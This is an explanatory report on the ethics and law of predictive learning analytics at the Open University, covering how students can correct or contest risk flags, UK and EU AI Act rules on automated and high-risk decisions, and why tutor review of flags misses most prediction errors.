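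Students can supply facts that are missing from their records, such as a habit of studying from print or a late loan. *Six Practical Recommendations Enabling Ethical Use of Predictive Learning Analytics* (Rets, Herodotou and Gillespie, 2023) reviews ten publications from four years of work on the OU's tutor dashboard. Its recommendations include involving a system's future users in its design and introduction, and making the system inclusive. The advice is based on experience with a live system, whereas most earlier research on the ethics of learning analytics was conceptual and represented institutions' views more than students'. But the review covered only one university's own tool, and Herodotou had led the tool's evaluation.

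FairAI4EdTech also gave students a version of the dashboard. DSIT reports that students benefited from seeing their study patterns but needed clear recommendations about what to do next. Students said similar things to Herodotou, Shrestha and colleagues in focus groups. DSIT adds that bias is less likely to affect who gets help when both tutor and student can see a prediction. A student can then report that a flag is wrong. A student the system missed may also know that the prediction is too optimistic, though a green symbol could persuade some students that they don't need to ask for help. In the summary, DSIT does not report whether the pilot reduced either kind of error.

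Students can correct a record more easily than they can contest a prediction. The 2014 policy promised them regular opportunities to update their data, and UK data protection law lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected. Staff can fix a factual error, such as a deadline extension missing from the record. A predicted 70% risk of not submitting is harder to challenge, because it may be accurate for students with the same record even if this student is about to submit. The framework proposes an independent process for complaints about data access and use, but no separate process for contesting a label. Students could contest a label by adding a note that staff see beside every flag.

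UK law, as rewritten by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, gives people stronger rights when software makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly important effect on a person. That person must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. These rights would probably apply if software refused a registration on its own. They probably don't apply to a reminder email, because its effect is too small, or to a tutor's decision to call someone. If a member of staff approved 300 refusals without reading them, that might not count as meaningful human involvement.

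### What the European Union treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including checks on accuracy and human oversight. It covers distance universities in Germany and Spain, for example, and can apply to a UK university if people in the EU use its system's results. Education is on the list partly because an AI system may determine the course of a person's education and career, the European Commission explains. Four uses are high-risk:

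- deciding who gets into an educational institution, or assigning people to institutions;
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning;
- assessing the level of education that a person will receive or can access;
- monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

The list does not name flags that prompt an offer of help. A flag that predicts only whether a student will submit the next assignment probably falls outside it, because submission is not a learning outcome and an offer of help does not determine anyone's level of education. A system that predicts grades is closer to being covered, especially if it also uses them to recommend what to study. A score that staff use to place students on an easier course probably falls within the third category.

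The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to clarify which systems count as high-risk. For education, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, refers to final assessments that feed into a decision about someone's educational path. This suggests that support flags fall outside the high-risk category, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

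If a student risk score is on the list, it would have no easy exemption. Some listed systems can avoid the high-risk category if they do only minor or preparatory tasks, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the text of the Act in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. Estimating a student's likely behaviour from personal records is profiling. Classification also depends on the provider's intended purpose, so the same model could be on the list when sold for placing students but not when sold for support calls.

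| Use of a prediction | UK rights over automated decisions | EU high-risk category |
|---|---|---|
| A tutor sees a flag and decides whether to call | Probably not | Probably not, but unsettled |
| Software emails every flagged student | Probably not | Probably not, but unsettled |
| Software refuses a registration | Probably | Probably |
| Staff use a score to choose a student's level | Only if their involvement is not meaningful | Probably |

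Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the EU has postponed the duties for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, which gives universities time to prepare. Until then, a student mislabelled by such a system has to rely on other laws, including data protection and discrimination law.

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Universities often defend their predictions by saying that a person makes the final decision. In the UK, human involvement can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. Under the EU's AI Act, it cannot change a system's purpose, so the European Commission says in its draft that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by adding human involvement.

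Human review helps with false alarms. A tutor who knows that a student works from a printed book can ignore the flag, and a short call can settle doubtful cases. But nothing on the dashboard prompts the tutor to check on an at-risk student whom the system failed to flag. Such students accounted for four-fifths of the errors in OU Analyse's confident predictions, so tutors who reviewed only the flags could have corrected at most a fifth of the errors.

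Tutors could also have increased the total number of errors. Dismissing 15% of the correct flags would have added about 400 missed students, more than the number of false alarms. This could easily happen if tutors trusted students who sounded confident on the phone. If they trusted students from some groups more often than others, human review would also create a new inequality.

Asking tutors to check all the unflagged students as well is a time-consuming remedy. At the rates in those predictions, a tutor with 20 students would typically have about 18 who were not flagged, and on average fewer than one of those 18 would miss the assignment.

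A better safeguard is to give tutors a second alert that does not depend on the first prediction. A sudden stop in activity could trigger it, a pattern Hlosta and colleagues noticed among missed students on modules with heavy website use. This alert could have brought 16% of the missed students to a tutor's attention, but the researchers found the pattern in past data, and it might work less well with new students. The alert would also come late, perhaps only days before the deadline.

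Most students the system misses would still have no alert, so they would depend on help the university offers everyone, such as a message before each deadline with a direct link to a tutor. The university would also have to make sure that tutors reply.
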